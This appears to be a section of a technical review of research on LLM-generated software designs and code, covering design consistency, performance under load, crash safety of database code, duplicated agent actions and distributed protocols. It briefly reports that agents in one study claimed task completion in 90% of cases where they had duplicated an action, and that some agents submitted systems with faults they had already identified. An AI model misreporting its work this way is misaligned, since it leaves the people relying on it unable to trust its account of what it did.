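Most of these studies ran each prompt once, so they can't show whether a second attempt would have produced a different design. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026) measured this variation in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*. "Reliability" in the title means the consistency of the models' answers. They did not score the scalability, availability or failure handling of the systems described.

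One study tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two tasks, a hospital billing system and a network of weather sensors. It used three wordings and three prompting methods for each task and ran every combination ten times, which produced 540 class diagrams. Class diagrams show the building blocks inside a program and how they relate, so they are more detailed than a diagram of services.

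The researchers combined two kinds of variation into a stability index:

stability = 1 / (1 + variance between wordings + variance between runs)

An index of 1 means that the measured variation was zero. GPT-4o mini scored 1 with every prompting method, yet with the ordinary prompt, none of its 30 diagrams of the hospital system contained any of the relationships in the reference design.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sensitive to wording, with an index of 0.77 for the ordinary prompt, but gave very similar answers when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Some of its diagrams consistently lacked critical relationships, and it often left out the link between a component and the interchangeable rules it was supposed to use. In the hospital system, such a link connects the component that processes bills to the different rules for insured, self-paying and government-funded patients. Gemini 2.5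 Flash's diagrams varied across both wordings and runs, including in their number of classes and relationships.

Showing the models pairs of better and worse designs helped in some cases. GPT-4o mini's F1 for relationships rose from 0 to 0.22 on the hospital task but fell from 0.12 to 0 on the sensor task. The reference design for the sensor task depended on the Observer pattern, in which a component automatically notifies others when something changes, but none of the 270 diagrams generated for that task used it. The researchers think the models missed the pattern because the task description doesn't name it and the need for it follows from how the system behaves over time. Many failure-handling problems similarly depend on the order of events.

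The models were already old when the study appeared, and each task had a single reference design, which a doctoral student drew up and another expert reviewed. A model that produced a different but valid structure would lose marks. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how current models perform. The distinction between consistency and correctness still applies to any model, because repeating a prompt can expose random mistakes but not one that the model makes every time. If the shop's owner asked for ten designs and all of them had automatic retries at every layer, the agreement could be reassuring even though every design could overload the database in the same way.

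## How generated systems perform under load

A diagram doesn't show how long each step takes, and ordinary tests of finished code rarely measure it. A March 2026 post on the KatanaQuant blog, *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code*, reports timings for a version of the SQLite database that a language model had rewritten in Rust. The rewrite had about 576,000 lines of code and passed its tests, but it took 1,815 milliseconds to look up 100 rows by primary key, the value that identifies each row. This was about 20,000 times as long as SQLite, which took 0.09 milliseconds.

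### A lookup that read the whole table

A database can find a row by reading the table from start to finish, which is a scan, or by using an index, a sorted structure in which each comparison rules out about half of the remaining rows. SQLite sorts a table by an internal row number. If a user declares a whole-number primary key, that column becomes another name for the row number, so the table serves as its own index. The rewrite went wrong in these steps:

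1. A program asks for the row whose "id" is 42, where "id" is the primary key.
2. The query planner, the part of the database that decides how to carry out each query, checks whether it can use an index.
3. SQLite's planner knows that "id" is the row number and goes almost directly to the row.
4. The rewrite's planner recognised the row number only by its built-in names, such as "rowid". It treated "id" as an ordinary column and scanned the whole table.

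Both methods find the same row, so a test that checks only the answer passes either way. The cost depends on the size of the table:

| Rows in the table | Rows read by a scan | Comparisons with an index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 | about 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 27 | 3.7 million |

Suppose the invented online shop's database takes a microsecond to check one row. In a test with 100 products, a lookup that scans every row takes a tenth of a millisecond, which is too short to notice. With a million products it takes a second, so by Little's law the shop's 50 connections can complete at most 50 lookups a second, while the sale needs 200.

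The scan can't explain the whole gap if the table was small. On 100 rows it accounts for a factor of about 14, and a factor of 20,000 would require roughly 370,000 rows. The post also lists smaller inefficiencies that slow every query.

One project can show that a large generated system may pass its tests and still be unusably slow at a basic task. It leaves open how often this happens, whether a person's first rewrite of SQLite would have done much better, and what the model would have produced if someone had given it the timings.

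### Generated databases that are fast

Other researchers did give their agents timings, with very different results. The engines in *Bespoke OLAP* (2026) were about 11 times as fast as DuckDB on one standard benchmark and 45 times as fast on another. Each took hours to generate and cost a few dollars. In *Demonstrating GenDB* (2026), agents worked for 91 minutes, at a cost of $14, to generate query code that ran 2.4 times as fast as DuckDB. Lao and Trummer, who also required proofs of correctness, spent $3,219 and reached 5.7 times DuckDB's speed on the same benchmark.

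An unnecessary scan would be obvious the first time anyone timed the database on a large table. The SQLite rewrite is therefore stronger evidence that tests should measure speed than that models can't write fast databases.

Code that runs fast at the data size used to test it may still fail on larger data. *From Custom-Fit to Portable* (2026) describes generated query code for graphics processors that outperformed every established engine in the comparison. When the researchers ran code generated for one data size on ten times as much data, only two of 13 queries returned correct answers.

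Yugabyte's *Benchmarking AI Coding Agents for Distributed SQL* reports that models tend to write code for PostgreSQL, which normally runs on one machine, even when the application's database spreads its data over several. Yugabyte sells a distributed database and recommends its own instruction file as the remedy, so this is weak evidence until someone else repeats the tests.

### Correct programs, different speeds

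Most measurements of efficiency use much smaller programs. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) timed 9,455 correct solutions by 13 current models in seven programming languages. The tasks were 99 programming puzzles and 10 larger programs that need a lot of computation. On the puzzles, 12 of the models got more than 90% of their attempts right, but their speed varied more. Correct solutions from the model with the slowest code took on average 1.6 times as long as those from the fastest, GPT-6 Astra. On the larger programs, the slowest took 3.6 times as long. The models that cost the most per correct solution did not write faster code than GPT-6 Astra.

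These differences are far smaller than the SQLite rewrite's factor of 20,000. A company could often make up for a factor of 1.6 by adding machines, but a scan takes longer and longer as the data grows. The study had no human-written solutions for comparison, so it doesn't show whether models write slower code than people do.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies. It cites an older benchmark, EffiBench, in which GPT-4's code took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written solutions. Kadam also tested 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code.

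*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026), however, found a serious weakness in EffiBench and three other older efficiency benchmarks. Each of their 1,538 tasks comes with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both 30 times and found the second measurably faster in only 6% of tasks. They then read 308 of the pairs that showed no difference. In 99, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement. In the other 209, it probably was better, but the test inputs were too small or too simple to show it. A test with 100 rows hides an unnecessary scan for the same reason. Rua and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing puzzles on which slow solutions take noticeably longer.

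When agents try to make existing programs faster, their results also vary more in speed than in correctness. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), 16 agents each tried 32 tasks. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, and 346 of those were at least 25% faster than the original program. One agent, using GPT-6.1 Terra, got every task right but scored lower overall than another that got four wrong.

None of these timings shows what happens when many users change the same data at once, which is the only time two common errors appear. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations runs first, as when two orders both read a stock figure of 1 and the last item is sold twice. In a deadlock, two operations each wait for the other and neither finishes. *CONCUR* (2026) found that these were the most frequent concurrency errors in model-written programs meant to do several things at once.

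### Fifty hours with ten clients

Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) ran whole generated applications under load in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*. They used Bolt, a service that builds applications from written requests, to generate the backends, or server sides, of four web applications. One turned images into an animation, one stored credit card passwords, one monitored running programs and one checked whether other services were online. All four passed their functional tests. The researchers then sent each one requests from ten simulated clients for 50 hours.

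Memory use grew in all four. The server running the password application used about 1.5 GB more at the end than at the start. At that rate, it would run out of its 16 GB in about three weeks. A team that restarted the application with every weekly release might not notice the growth until releases paused, for example over a holiday.

Response times rose in two applications and fell in the other two. They rose most in the image converter, but it is unclear by how much. The increase is about 770 milliseconds an hour in the paper's text but a thousandth of that in its tables. The larger figure would add 38 seconds over the test, which doesn't fit an average response time of 2.6 seconds.

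This is direct evidence that generated backends can pass functional tests and then deteriorate in use. The researchers did not test human-written versions, so the results do not show whether generated backends deteriorate more than other software. Engineers have known for decades that ordinary programs leak memory too. The test also used only ten clients, so it provides little evidence about how the backends would handle a sudden rush of customers.

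### Finding the slow part of a running system

Agents can also look for performance problems in existing systems. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added common design flaws to seven microservice applications, including the Hotel Reservation system that Sahu and colleagues used. In some cases, for example, services exchanged too many small messages or all depended on one database. This produced 65 slow but working systems. Agents had two hours to speed up each one without adding hardware or weakening security or transactions.

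The score is the share of the lost speed that the agent recovered:

score = 100 × (latency before the repair − latency after it) / (latency before the repair − latency without the flaw)

In 1,755 runs across nine combinations of model and harness, the best combination had an average score of 42. An agent would get that score if a flaw raised average latency from 100 to 200 milliseconds and the agent brought it down to 158. The most common failure was a change that kept the system working and stayed within the rules but didn't make the system faster.

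The agents evidently found it harder to locate the bottleneck than to write valid code. Supporters of machine checks could object that the instructions did not tell agents to measure performance, although the agents could run the load test. The researchers used three models, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They scored average latency, not tail latency.

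### Agents that choose their own load

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a load test of complete generated designs. Each agent had eight hours to redesign a minimal serving system, the software that runs a language model and answers requests to it. The agent also had to decide how many user sessions the server should handle at once.

The score is the value of the requests answered on time, divided by the cost of the processors. For example, $3.65 worth of on-time answers using $0.83 of processor time scores 4.40. Accepting more sessions helps only while the answers still arrive on time. In one trial, Claude Opus 5.5 tested its server with 20 sessions. The total value rose, but only 64% of it came from answers within the time limits, so Claude went back to 16 sessions.

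The researchers rebuilt each system in a fresh environment, replayed recorded coding sessions for 30 minutes and checked the answers. Eleven models each worked on three setups, and 22 of the 33 resulting systems passed. Thirteen systems beat the better of vLLM and SGLang, two established serving systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the largest gain, with a system that scored 2.97 compared with 0.61 for vLLM. Two models, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed on all three setups.

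This, together with the consensus protocol from Burgelin and colleagues, which had lower average latency than published alternatives, is good evidence that agents can design fast systems when they can measure them. But the measurements have to resemble real use. One agent rejected an optimization after testing it on random text, although replaying real sessions showed that it helped. Some agents relied on short tests or sent requests one at a time, so they missed stalls on long inputs or crashes when requests interacted. Agents sometimes submitted systems with faults they had already identified.

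The replay was also a closed system, so a slow server received less work than it would during a real sale.

### Few tests of whole designs

Few researchers have tested whole generated designs under load. Santos and colleagues tested four ordinary web backends, and Zhong and colleagues tested one specialised kind of system. Zhang and colleagues started from applications that people had designed. None of these studies gave people and models the same requirements for an ordinary backend, including a stated load, and then tested both sets of designs.

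Reliability also gets little attention in reviews of the research. Kadam's review, which covers studies up to October 2026, excludes reliability because it is "rarely measurable" on tasks that involve one function or one code repository. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers on qualities other than correctness. Reliability accounted for only 5.2% of the topics recorded, compared with 33.6% for security and 23.3% for performance efficiency.

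Testing time is probably part of the reason. A puzzle takes seconds to run, while Santos and colleagues needed 200 hours to test four small applications. The benchmarks also count different things, so nobody can combine their results into a figure for how often generated designs fail under load.

### Predicting load before anything runs

Engineers can estimate some load problems before a system exists by looking at how closely its parts depend on one another. In *Automated Assessment of the Relationship Between Microservice Architectures and Performance*, Avritzer, Janes and colleagues (2026) load-tested five microservice systems that people had written. Operations with more dependencies tended to respond more slowly, with a correlation of 0.68. The dependencies may not have caused the delay, because an operation that does more work may need both more dependencies and more time. The correlation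 is still a reason to carefully check designs like the one o3 drew for the veterinary clinic, which has almost twice as many links as the existing system.

A better estimate starts from how much processor time each operation needs. TeaStore, a small web shop that researchers use for experiments, shows how the calculation works. A login takes its authentication service 7.77 milliseconds of processor time. Each copy of the service may use 0.8 of a processor core, or 800 milliseconds of processor time per second, so one copy can handle at most

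800 / 7.77 ≈ 103 logins a second

Delays begin well before that limit. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one request served at a time,

response time = service time / (1 − utilization)

where utilization is the share of capacity in use. At 0.8 of a core, each login takes 9.7 milliseconds if nobody else is waiting. The formula gives about 19 milliseconds at 50 logins a second, 77 at 90 and 340 at 100.

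The 7.77 is hard to know before anyone has built the service. In the 2026 paper *GARMA*, Hummel, Fuchß and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate such figures from a map of which operations call each other, a description of the expected load and hardware, and outline code with comments. GPT-5 first fills in a questionnaire about performance, then divides each operation into steps and estimates a best and a worst case for each step. Another call to the model checks the results for inconsistencies.

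The researchers ran TeaStore at 20 requests a second and compared its measured processor times with the predictions. The table shows five of the 12 operations they list. Its last column gives the share of measurements that fell between the predicted best and worst cases.

| Operation | Measured mean (ms) | Predicted mean (ms) | Measurements within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in (authentication) | 7.77 | 7.11 | 99.8% |
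| Show the start page (web interface) | 2.58 | 2.44 | 86.4% |
| Add to basket (web interface) | 1.74 | 1.77 | 90.1% |
| Log out (authentication) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 15.0% |
| Find a product (database service) | 0.30 | 4.07 | 0.0% |

The measured mean fell within the predicted range for nine of the 12 operations. The paper reports 85% coverage for steps that users see directly, but the plain average over all 12 operations is 61%. When GPT-5 estimated the times in a single step, without the rest of the process, that average was 28%.

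Even an accurate prediction can be too broad for planning. The predicted range for a login is 3.4 to 10.8 milliseconds, so one copy of the service could handle between 74 and 235 logins a second. To serve 200 logins a second, a team might need anywhere from one to three copies based on the prediction, and two based on the measured figure.

The estimate of processor time for finding a product was more than 13 times too high. Hummel and colleagues think this is because the model counted time spent waiting for the database as processor time. Their method predicts only processor time, and they did not assess latency.

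Besides processor times, a performance model needs the services, the connections between them, the machines and the users' behaviour. Building one by hand took about 200 minutes in an earlier study of a single web server scenario. *AutoPCM* (Hummel, Fuchß and colleagues, 2026) automates the job with GPT-5.4. One agent collects facts from diagrams and documents. Four others then describe the components, their connections, the hardware and the users, and a conventional program checks that the pieces fit together. Engineers can load the resulting model into a simulator to predict response times as the number of users grows.

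Of 220 generated models, 205 met the simulator's formal rules. All 100 models of TeaStore were valid, as were 105 of the 120 models of Corona-Warn-App, Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. In most of the invalid models, users called operations that the design didn't contain. The researchers think GPT-5.4 relied on information about the app from its training instead of the documents. On average, the generated models were 86% similar in structure to models made by people.

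Hummel and colleagues did not check whether simulations of these models predict real response times. A model with the right components and realistic processor times might still not predict the failure during the shop's sale if it left out the wait for the stock figure.

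## How generated code behaves when it crashes

A performance model can predict how busy a service will be, but not what state its data will be in if it stops halfway through a job. Servers routinely stop partway through jobs because a team installs a new version, a job exceeds its time limit or a machine runs out of memory. An operator or another program then runs the job again. If the code isn't crash-safe, the crash can leave the data half-updated, for example with money taken from one account but not added to the other. The second run can also repeat work that the first had already done.

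Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, tested generated code for both problems. They crashed 9,100 short programs on purpose, ran each one again and checked the data. Many programs survived only because of a default setting in the database library, and failed when the researchers changed that setting.

### A refund that pays out twice

One task is to write a function that refunds an online shop order as credit. One model's answer was short and readable, and it passed every functional test. It adds the refund to the customer's credit, marks the order as refunded, and then calls "commit", the command that completes a transaction.

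Suppose the server restarts after the function has added the credit but before it has marked the order. What happens next depends on how the rest of the application opened its database connection, which the function never mentions. Python programs usually reach the SQLite database through a library called sqlite3. In its default mode, the library opens a transaction by itself before the first change and keeps it open until the commit. In autocommit mode, it saves each change immediately. For an order worth 50, the two modes give different results:

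| Moment | Default mode | Autocommit mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refund | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 0, order paid |
| After the crash | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order paid |
| After the second run | Credit 50, order refunded | Credit 100, order refunded |

In the default mode, the crash discards the unfinished refund, so the second run starts with nothing refunded. In autocommit mode, the credit is saved but the order is not yet marked as refunded, so the second run pays the customer again. A function that opens its own transaction with BEGIN pays the customer only once in either mode.

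Both modes are common. Django, a popular Python web framework, uses autocommit by default, according to its *Database transactions*. It can wrap each web request in a transaction, but developers have to turn this on. The usual Python library for PostgreSQL opens transactions automatically, as sqlite3 does. A developer could therefore copy the refund function unchanged from one working application to another and lose the protection.

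### How the crash tests worked

Mahmud and colleagues wrote 24 requests of the kind a developer might give a coding assistant. Eleven involve only a database, eight combine a database with something outside it, such as an email or a file, and five involve only files. The basic version of each request does not mention crashes.

Ten models answered each request ten times in each of up to four wordings. Six were small coding models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that the researchers ran on their own processors. The other four, which they used over the internet through an API (a connection for programs), were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b. The API models were mostly larger and newer than the local ones and, unlike them, reasoned before answering.

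The researchers first ran every program normally and kept those that gave the right result. They then crashed each one just before a database command, file change or email, ran it again with the same inputs, and did the same at each later point of this kind. In loops, they crashed the program at the first, middle and last repetitions. This produced about 202,000 test scenarios.

Some programs made "unique" identifiers from the clock, so rerunning them within the same second looked safe, but rerunning them a second later did not. The researchers therefore started every program at the same simulated time and reran it ten simulated minutes later.

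They sorted the working programs into three classes:

- **Unsafe:** some crash leaves the data half-updated even in the default mode.
- **Safe by accident:** no crash does this in the default mode, but the program fails in autocommit mode.
- **Safe by design:** no crash leaves the data half-updated in either mode.

A program that is safe by design can still repeat work, for example by adding the same delivery to the stock twice. The researchers therefore also counted fully crash-safe programs, which worked in both modes and finished the job exactly once when run again after any crash.

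To check the test program, two people classified 48 of the results without seeing how the program had classified them. They agreed with the program on 43. The other five depended on how to apply the rules, for example whether a leftover file that no record points to counts as damage.

### Less safe than it looked

With the basic requests, 2,049 of 2,400 programs worked. A crash left 39% of these half-updated even in the default mode. The figure was 50% for the local models and 26% for the API models. These rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, as some of the individual results show:

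| Task | Unsafe | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order | 0% | 74% |
| Place an order | 1% | 53% |
| Receive a stock delivery | 4% | 82% |
| Mark an order paid and send an email | 42% | 0% |
| Store an uploaded file and its record | 100% | 0% |

On the database-only tasks, 8% of working programs were unsafe, a low rate that came largely from the database library. Across all the database tasks, 1,092 programs survived every crash in the library's default mode, but 54% of them failed in autocommit mode. That failure rate ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a local model.

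The 54% is stronger evidence than the 39%, because the researchers judged each program twice, changing only the database setting. Differences between models or prompts can't explain why the same program passed one test and failed the other. The exact share would still change with other tasks, and the study covers only one programming language and one database.

Only 7% of programs from the local models and 33% from the API models were fully crash-safe. Qwen3-Coder-30B did worst, at 2%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 60%. These rates would probably be lower in real use, because the tests didn't simulate power cuts or crashes during recovery.

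Nobody gave the same tasks to human programmers, whose code may depend on the same default. Yuan and colleagues found similarly basic error-handling mistakes behind most of the catastrophic failures they studied in human-written systems. The crash study is therefore evidence that a passing test can be misleading, but not that models write less crash-safe code than people do.

### A block that opens no transaction

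Of the working database programs, 70% did nothing to control transactions. Another 19% opened their own with BEGIN, and none of these was safe by accident. The remaining programs, about 12%, used a Python construction that begins "with conn:", where "conn" is the database connection. A refund written this way might look like this:

```python
with conn:
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 50 WHERE id = 7")
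    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = 42")
```

In the default mode, the database saves both changes or neither, as the layout suggests, because the first change opens a transaction and the end of the block commits it. But according to the Python documentation, the block "neither implicitly opens a new transaction nor closes the connection". In autocommit mode there is no transaction to commit, so the block does nothing and the library saves each change separately.

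Of the programs that used this block, 73% were safe by accident. Of the programs with no transaction control, 42% were safe by accident and another 37% were unsafe even in the default mode.

### Emails, files and new columns

Rolling back a transaction can't undo a sent email, just as it can't undo a card charge. If the example shop sends a confirmation email before recording that it was sent, a crash between the two steps makes the second run send the email again. If it records the email as sent first, a crash before sending means the customer never gets it.

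As with card payments, sending the email first is safe if the second run reuses the same idempotency key. According to the requests in the study, the email service accepted such keys. Using one took a single extra argument, but many programs omitted it. Across the eight tasks that combined a database with an outside effect, 60% of working programs were unsafe.

The rate was 68% on the tasks that involved only files. A program that overwrites a settings file often empties it first, so a crash before it writes the new text leaves the file empty. The standard remedy is to write the new text to a second file and then rename that file over the old one, but 79% of the working programs for saving a user's setting were unsafe.

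The sqlite3 library automatically opens a transaction before a program adds, changes or deletes rows, but not before it adds a column to a table. On the task that required a new column, 98% of the local models' working programs were unsafe in the default mode.

### Unable, or never asked?

None of these requests mentioned crashes, so the failures could reflect missing instructions rather than a lack of ability. To test this, Mahmud and colleagues added one sentence to the requests and repeated the tasks. The table shows the share of working database programs whose data a crash left half-updated in autocommit mode.

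| Extra sentence | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
| Data must stay consistent after a crash, and running the code again must be safe | 52% | 27% |

Naming the mode in the prompt made no clear difference to the local models. Their results were nearly the same when the researchers named the default mode instead. These models kept writing code that needed an automatic transaction, even after being told there wouldn't be one.

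The information reduced the API models' unsafe share by about 30 percentage points, as much as asking directly for crash safety did. The sentence about the default mode had only a small effect on the two API models that also received it, so the improvement came mostly from what the prompt said rather than from the presence of a note.

Across all 24 tasks in the default mode, asking for crash safety reduced the unsafe share from 26% to 6% for the API models and from 50% to 37% for the local ones. The share of working programs that repeated work fell from 18% to 0.3% for the API models, but only from 33% to 29% for the local ones, although the request had said that running the code again must be safe. The local models also produced fewer working programs when asked for crash safety. If those failures count too, the local models' improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

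The API models therefore failed mostly because the requirement was unstated, while the local models often couldn't meet it even when it was stated. This partly supports the view that models need a human architect, since somebody has to know that crashes matter and say so. Telling the models only that the code would run in production was much less effective.

To write crash-safe database code for autocommit mode, Gemma 4 needed a prompt that both asked for crash safety and named the mode. When the prompt asked only for crash safety, Gemma 4 wrote unsafe code in 2% of cases in the default mode, but in autocommit mode a crash left 51% of its programs half-updated. When the prompt also named the mode, that share fell to 2%.

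### Repairing the unsafe programs

The researchers then asked all ten models to repair each of 265 unsafe programs written by the local models. In every repair prompt, they told the model that the process could be killed at any point and that the program had failed a test. A repair counted only if the program worked, survived every crash in both modes and never repeated work.

On the first attempt, the API models repaired between 85% and 98% of the programs. A second attempt at the failures raised this to between 95% and 99%. The local models repaired between 1% and 52% on the first attempt, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, had repaired 61% after the second. Between 13% and 34% of the local models' repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original program didn't have.

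Qwen3-Coder-30B and Gemma 4 26B are close in size, but on average Qwen3-Coder repaired 29% of the programs on the first attempt and Gemma 4 repaired 97%, so size doesn't explain the gap. Gemma 4 still repaired 86% when the researchers turned its reasoning off.

Detailed feedback helped surprisingly little. Including the exact crash that caused the failure in the prompt raised the success rate by an average of 3 points over a prompt that only reported that the program had failed. A diagnosis from a program that reads the code without running it raised it by 5 points. A team still needs the crash test, however, to learn that a program is unsafe.

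The API models repaired other models' code, so the experiment doesn't show how well they find flaws in their own. It also didn't test repair prompts on code that was already safe. Running a repair prompt on all code could break safe code, because the prompt would tell the model that the code had failed a test.

### Newer models that make the calls themselves

None of the ten models was among the strongest of late 2026. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Microsoft researcher Li (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a related problem. These models acted as agents instead of writing programs. They charged cards, sent emails and installed software through six simulated services while Li injected faults.

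In the simplest fault, the service carries out a request but its reply gets lost. The six stronger models repeated the action in only 0.5% of such cases, because they almost always checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Removing the instruction to do everything exactly once made no difference to the strongest models.

The same check fails if the original request is only delayed:

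1. An agent asks for a charge, and the request times out while still on its way.
2. The agent looks at the list of charges and finds nothing.
3. It sends the request again, and the service charges the card.
4. The delayed request arrives, and the service charges the card a second time.

The stronger models duplicated the action in 56% of these cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. When the network delivered a request twice without reporting an error, the stronger models duplicated the action 74% of the time, since nothing prompted the agents to check.

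Li proves that better judgement can't fully solve the delayed case, because a delayed request looks exactly like a lost one until it arrives. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must eventually resend it, so a long enough delay will make the agent duplicate a request that was only late. Waiting before the check is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In a test with delays of up to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour acted exactly once in 84% of cases and took 50 simulated minutes on average. When every service accepted idempotency keys, agents succeeded in 92% of cases and took less than a minute.

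Over the wider set of faults, keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates happened when an agent sent its first request without a key or made a new key for the retry, which is the same mistake as creating the invented shop's payment token in the wrong layer. Whether the payment service accepts keys is an architectural decision. If it doesn't, the order service can't reliably prevent duplicates, whoever writes the code.

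The services were simulated, so the percentages depend on the faults Li chose. In 90% of the cases in which an agent duplicated something, it reported that it had completed the task, which should worry anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its work.

### Killing both copies at once

The models in the crash study wrote each program in a single response, without tools or tests. *From specification to stress test* (Garner, 2026) describes what happened when an agent could crash its own system. Garner is chief technology officer of JUXT, the software company that develops Allium, a language for specifying how software should behave. Claude Code wrote a warehouse stock-tracking system from 3,000 lines of Allium. Several copies of the system process every event and compare their results.

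The first version took 50 minutes and passed 103 unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. After some further work, Garner ran a load test, and every request failed. Each copy was waiting for another to confirm its results, but no code connected them. The specification described each component in detail but did not cover the connection between them.

Once the system was fast enough, Claude wrote crash tests that moved stock between warehouses and checked the totals. A negative stock level would mean the system had applied a request twice. The tests killed the main copy, the backup, both at once, and a copy that was still recovering. The system passed three of the four tests on the first run.

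The generated code failed when both copies crashed together. Each copy records its position in the list of events. After the crash, a recovering copy announced its old position before it had finished restoring its data, so other copies skipped events they still needed. Claude found the cause and delayed the announcement until recovery was complete. All four tests then passed when Claude repeated them.

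This is one project, described by a company that promotes the method, and its four tests cover few of the ways such a system can fail. It is still useful evidence that an agent can repair a difficult recovery flaw when a test reproduces it. The 103 passing unit tests had not revealed the flaw. The choice of test matters as much for agents as for people, since an agent that crash-tested the refund function only in the default mode would find nothing to fix.

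### Lost, late and repeated messages

When several machines share a job, one can stop while another keeps running, and messages between them can go missing. Das and Coyne (2026) simulated these conditions in *Testing LLM-Generated Distributed Protocol Code*. They had models write code for three protocols, then made the network lose, delay and duplicate messages.

In two-phase commit, a coordinator checks whether every machine can save a change, and tells them to go ahead only if all of them can. A machine that has agreed to the change can't safely commit or cancel it alone, so if the coordinator's final instruction gets lost, the code has to resend it or request it. In a ring election, machines arranged in a circle choose a leader by passing messages around. In Raft, a consensus protocol, the machines elect a leader that puts commands in order and copies them to the others. Raft has to handle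 leaders that fail, votes that arrive after the next election has begun, and machines that missed some of the commands.

Das and Coyne found that models did well on simpler protocols and at completing partly written code, but struggled with complex consensus algorithms. The models were also inconsistent at debugging, and larger ones weren't reliably better. The abstract of their June 2026 talk doesn't name the models or give failure rates, so it is weak evidence about the best current models. However, the findings fit those of Burgelin and colleagues a few months later, who saw protocols written by a general coding agent become unavailable even though most of the machines had survived.

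People struggle with Raft too. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Lim reports that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested, including established ones that companies had used for years. Its engineers found them by sending random commands to three machines and disrupting the network, without needing to crash a machine. At one point, three machines that had agreed on 243 commands carried out different versions of the 244th.

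One of the bugs was in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools depend on. Its programmers had added a shortcut that handles a leader's regular "still here" messages separately from other work, probably to avoid unnecessary elections. If such a message from a new leader arrives at exactly the wrong moment, the old leader can label its own command as the new leader's. Different machines may then accept different commands for the same position in the list. Two other bugs could leave a machine permanently stuck. In one, a machine could win an election and then reject every request until someone restarted it.

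Antithesis sells the platform that found these bugs, though it has published a detailed account of how each one in HashiCorp Raft happens. Given these bugs, a model's failure to write a correct Raft does not by itself show that a person would have done better. To find out, researchers would have to test generated and established versions under the same network faults, which neither Antithesis nor the Boston researchers report doing.

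## Which design flaws reviewers miss

Many teams have someone read a change before release because reading takes less work than building a crash test. But a refund function that pays a customer twice can be short and clear, so a reviewer could easily approve it. Whether reviewers notice a flaw depends partly on what makes it hard to see.

### Five reasons people overlook a flaw

Sometimes the flaw is something the design leaves out. The invented shop's design describes retries at every layer but sets no timeout for the call to the payment service, which could hold up every order if it stalled. A reviewer can find this omission by asking, "What happens if this call never gets an answer?"

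Reviewers also miss flaws that look like safeguards. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. A language model writes an assertion for it, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. This assertion checks the answer only when the function returns true, so a broken function that always returned false would pass. The Python block that opens no transaction is a similar case. It helps to ask which fault would trigger a safeguard and whether anyone has tested it by causing that fault.

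Individually sound parts can also fail together, as the DynamoDB Enactors did when one acted between another's check and its update. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to consider what another part could change between one step and the next.

Some flaws are visible only to a reader who does the arithmetic. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted one in a Java program that draws a maze as text, row by row. The original program adds each row to a buffer. The altered one joins each row to the text so far, which makes Java copy all of that text again. For n rows, it copies

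1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

rows in total. That is 210 for a maze of 20 rows and about 50 million for one of 10,000, although the picture is the same. The question here is, "How much work does this do if the input is a hundred times larger?"

Finally, a design can rely on a default or convention that nobody wrote down, as the refund function relied on its database library's transaction mode. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function, "interpolate_rate", with a planted bug in how it estimated values between known ones. In all five runs, an AI reviewer objected to an assumption about sorting and declared the implementation correct. Asking what the code assumes about its surroundings, and where it states those assumptions, would point a reviewer towards the problem.

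### What people found before AI wrote the code

Human reviewers have long commented more on how code is written than on what it does. Tufano and colleagues cite research by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues reviewers found concerned evolvability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code. The other 23% concerned its behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also concludes that most problems fixed during review are about evolvability.

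These figures describe what reviewers found, so they can't show what reviewers missed. Code may simply contain more clumsy structure than wrong behaviour, especially if its author has already tested it. To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many defects the code contains, so they usually plant the defects themselves.

### Right and wrong assertions

Kaufman and Murali tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer judged whether assertions written by older OpenAI models for short functions were correct. The researchers chose 26 functions and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

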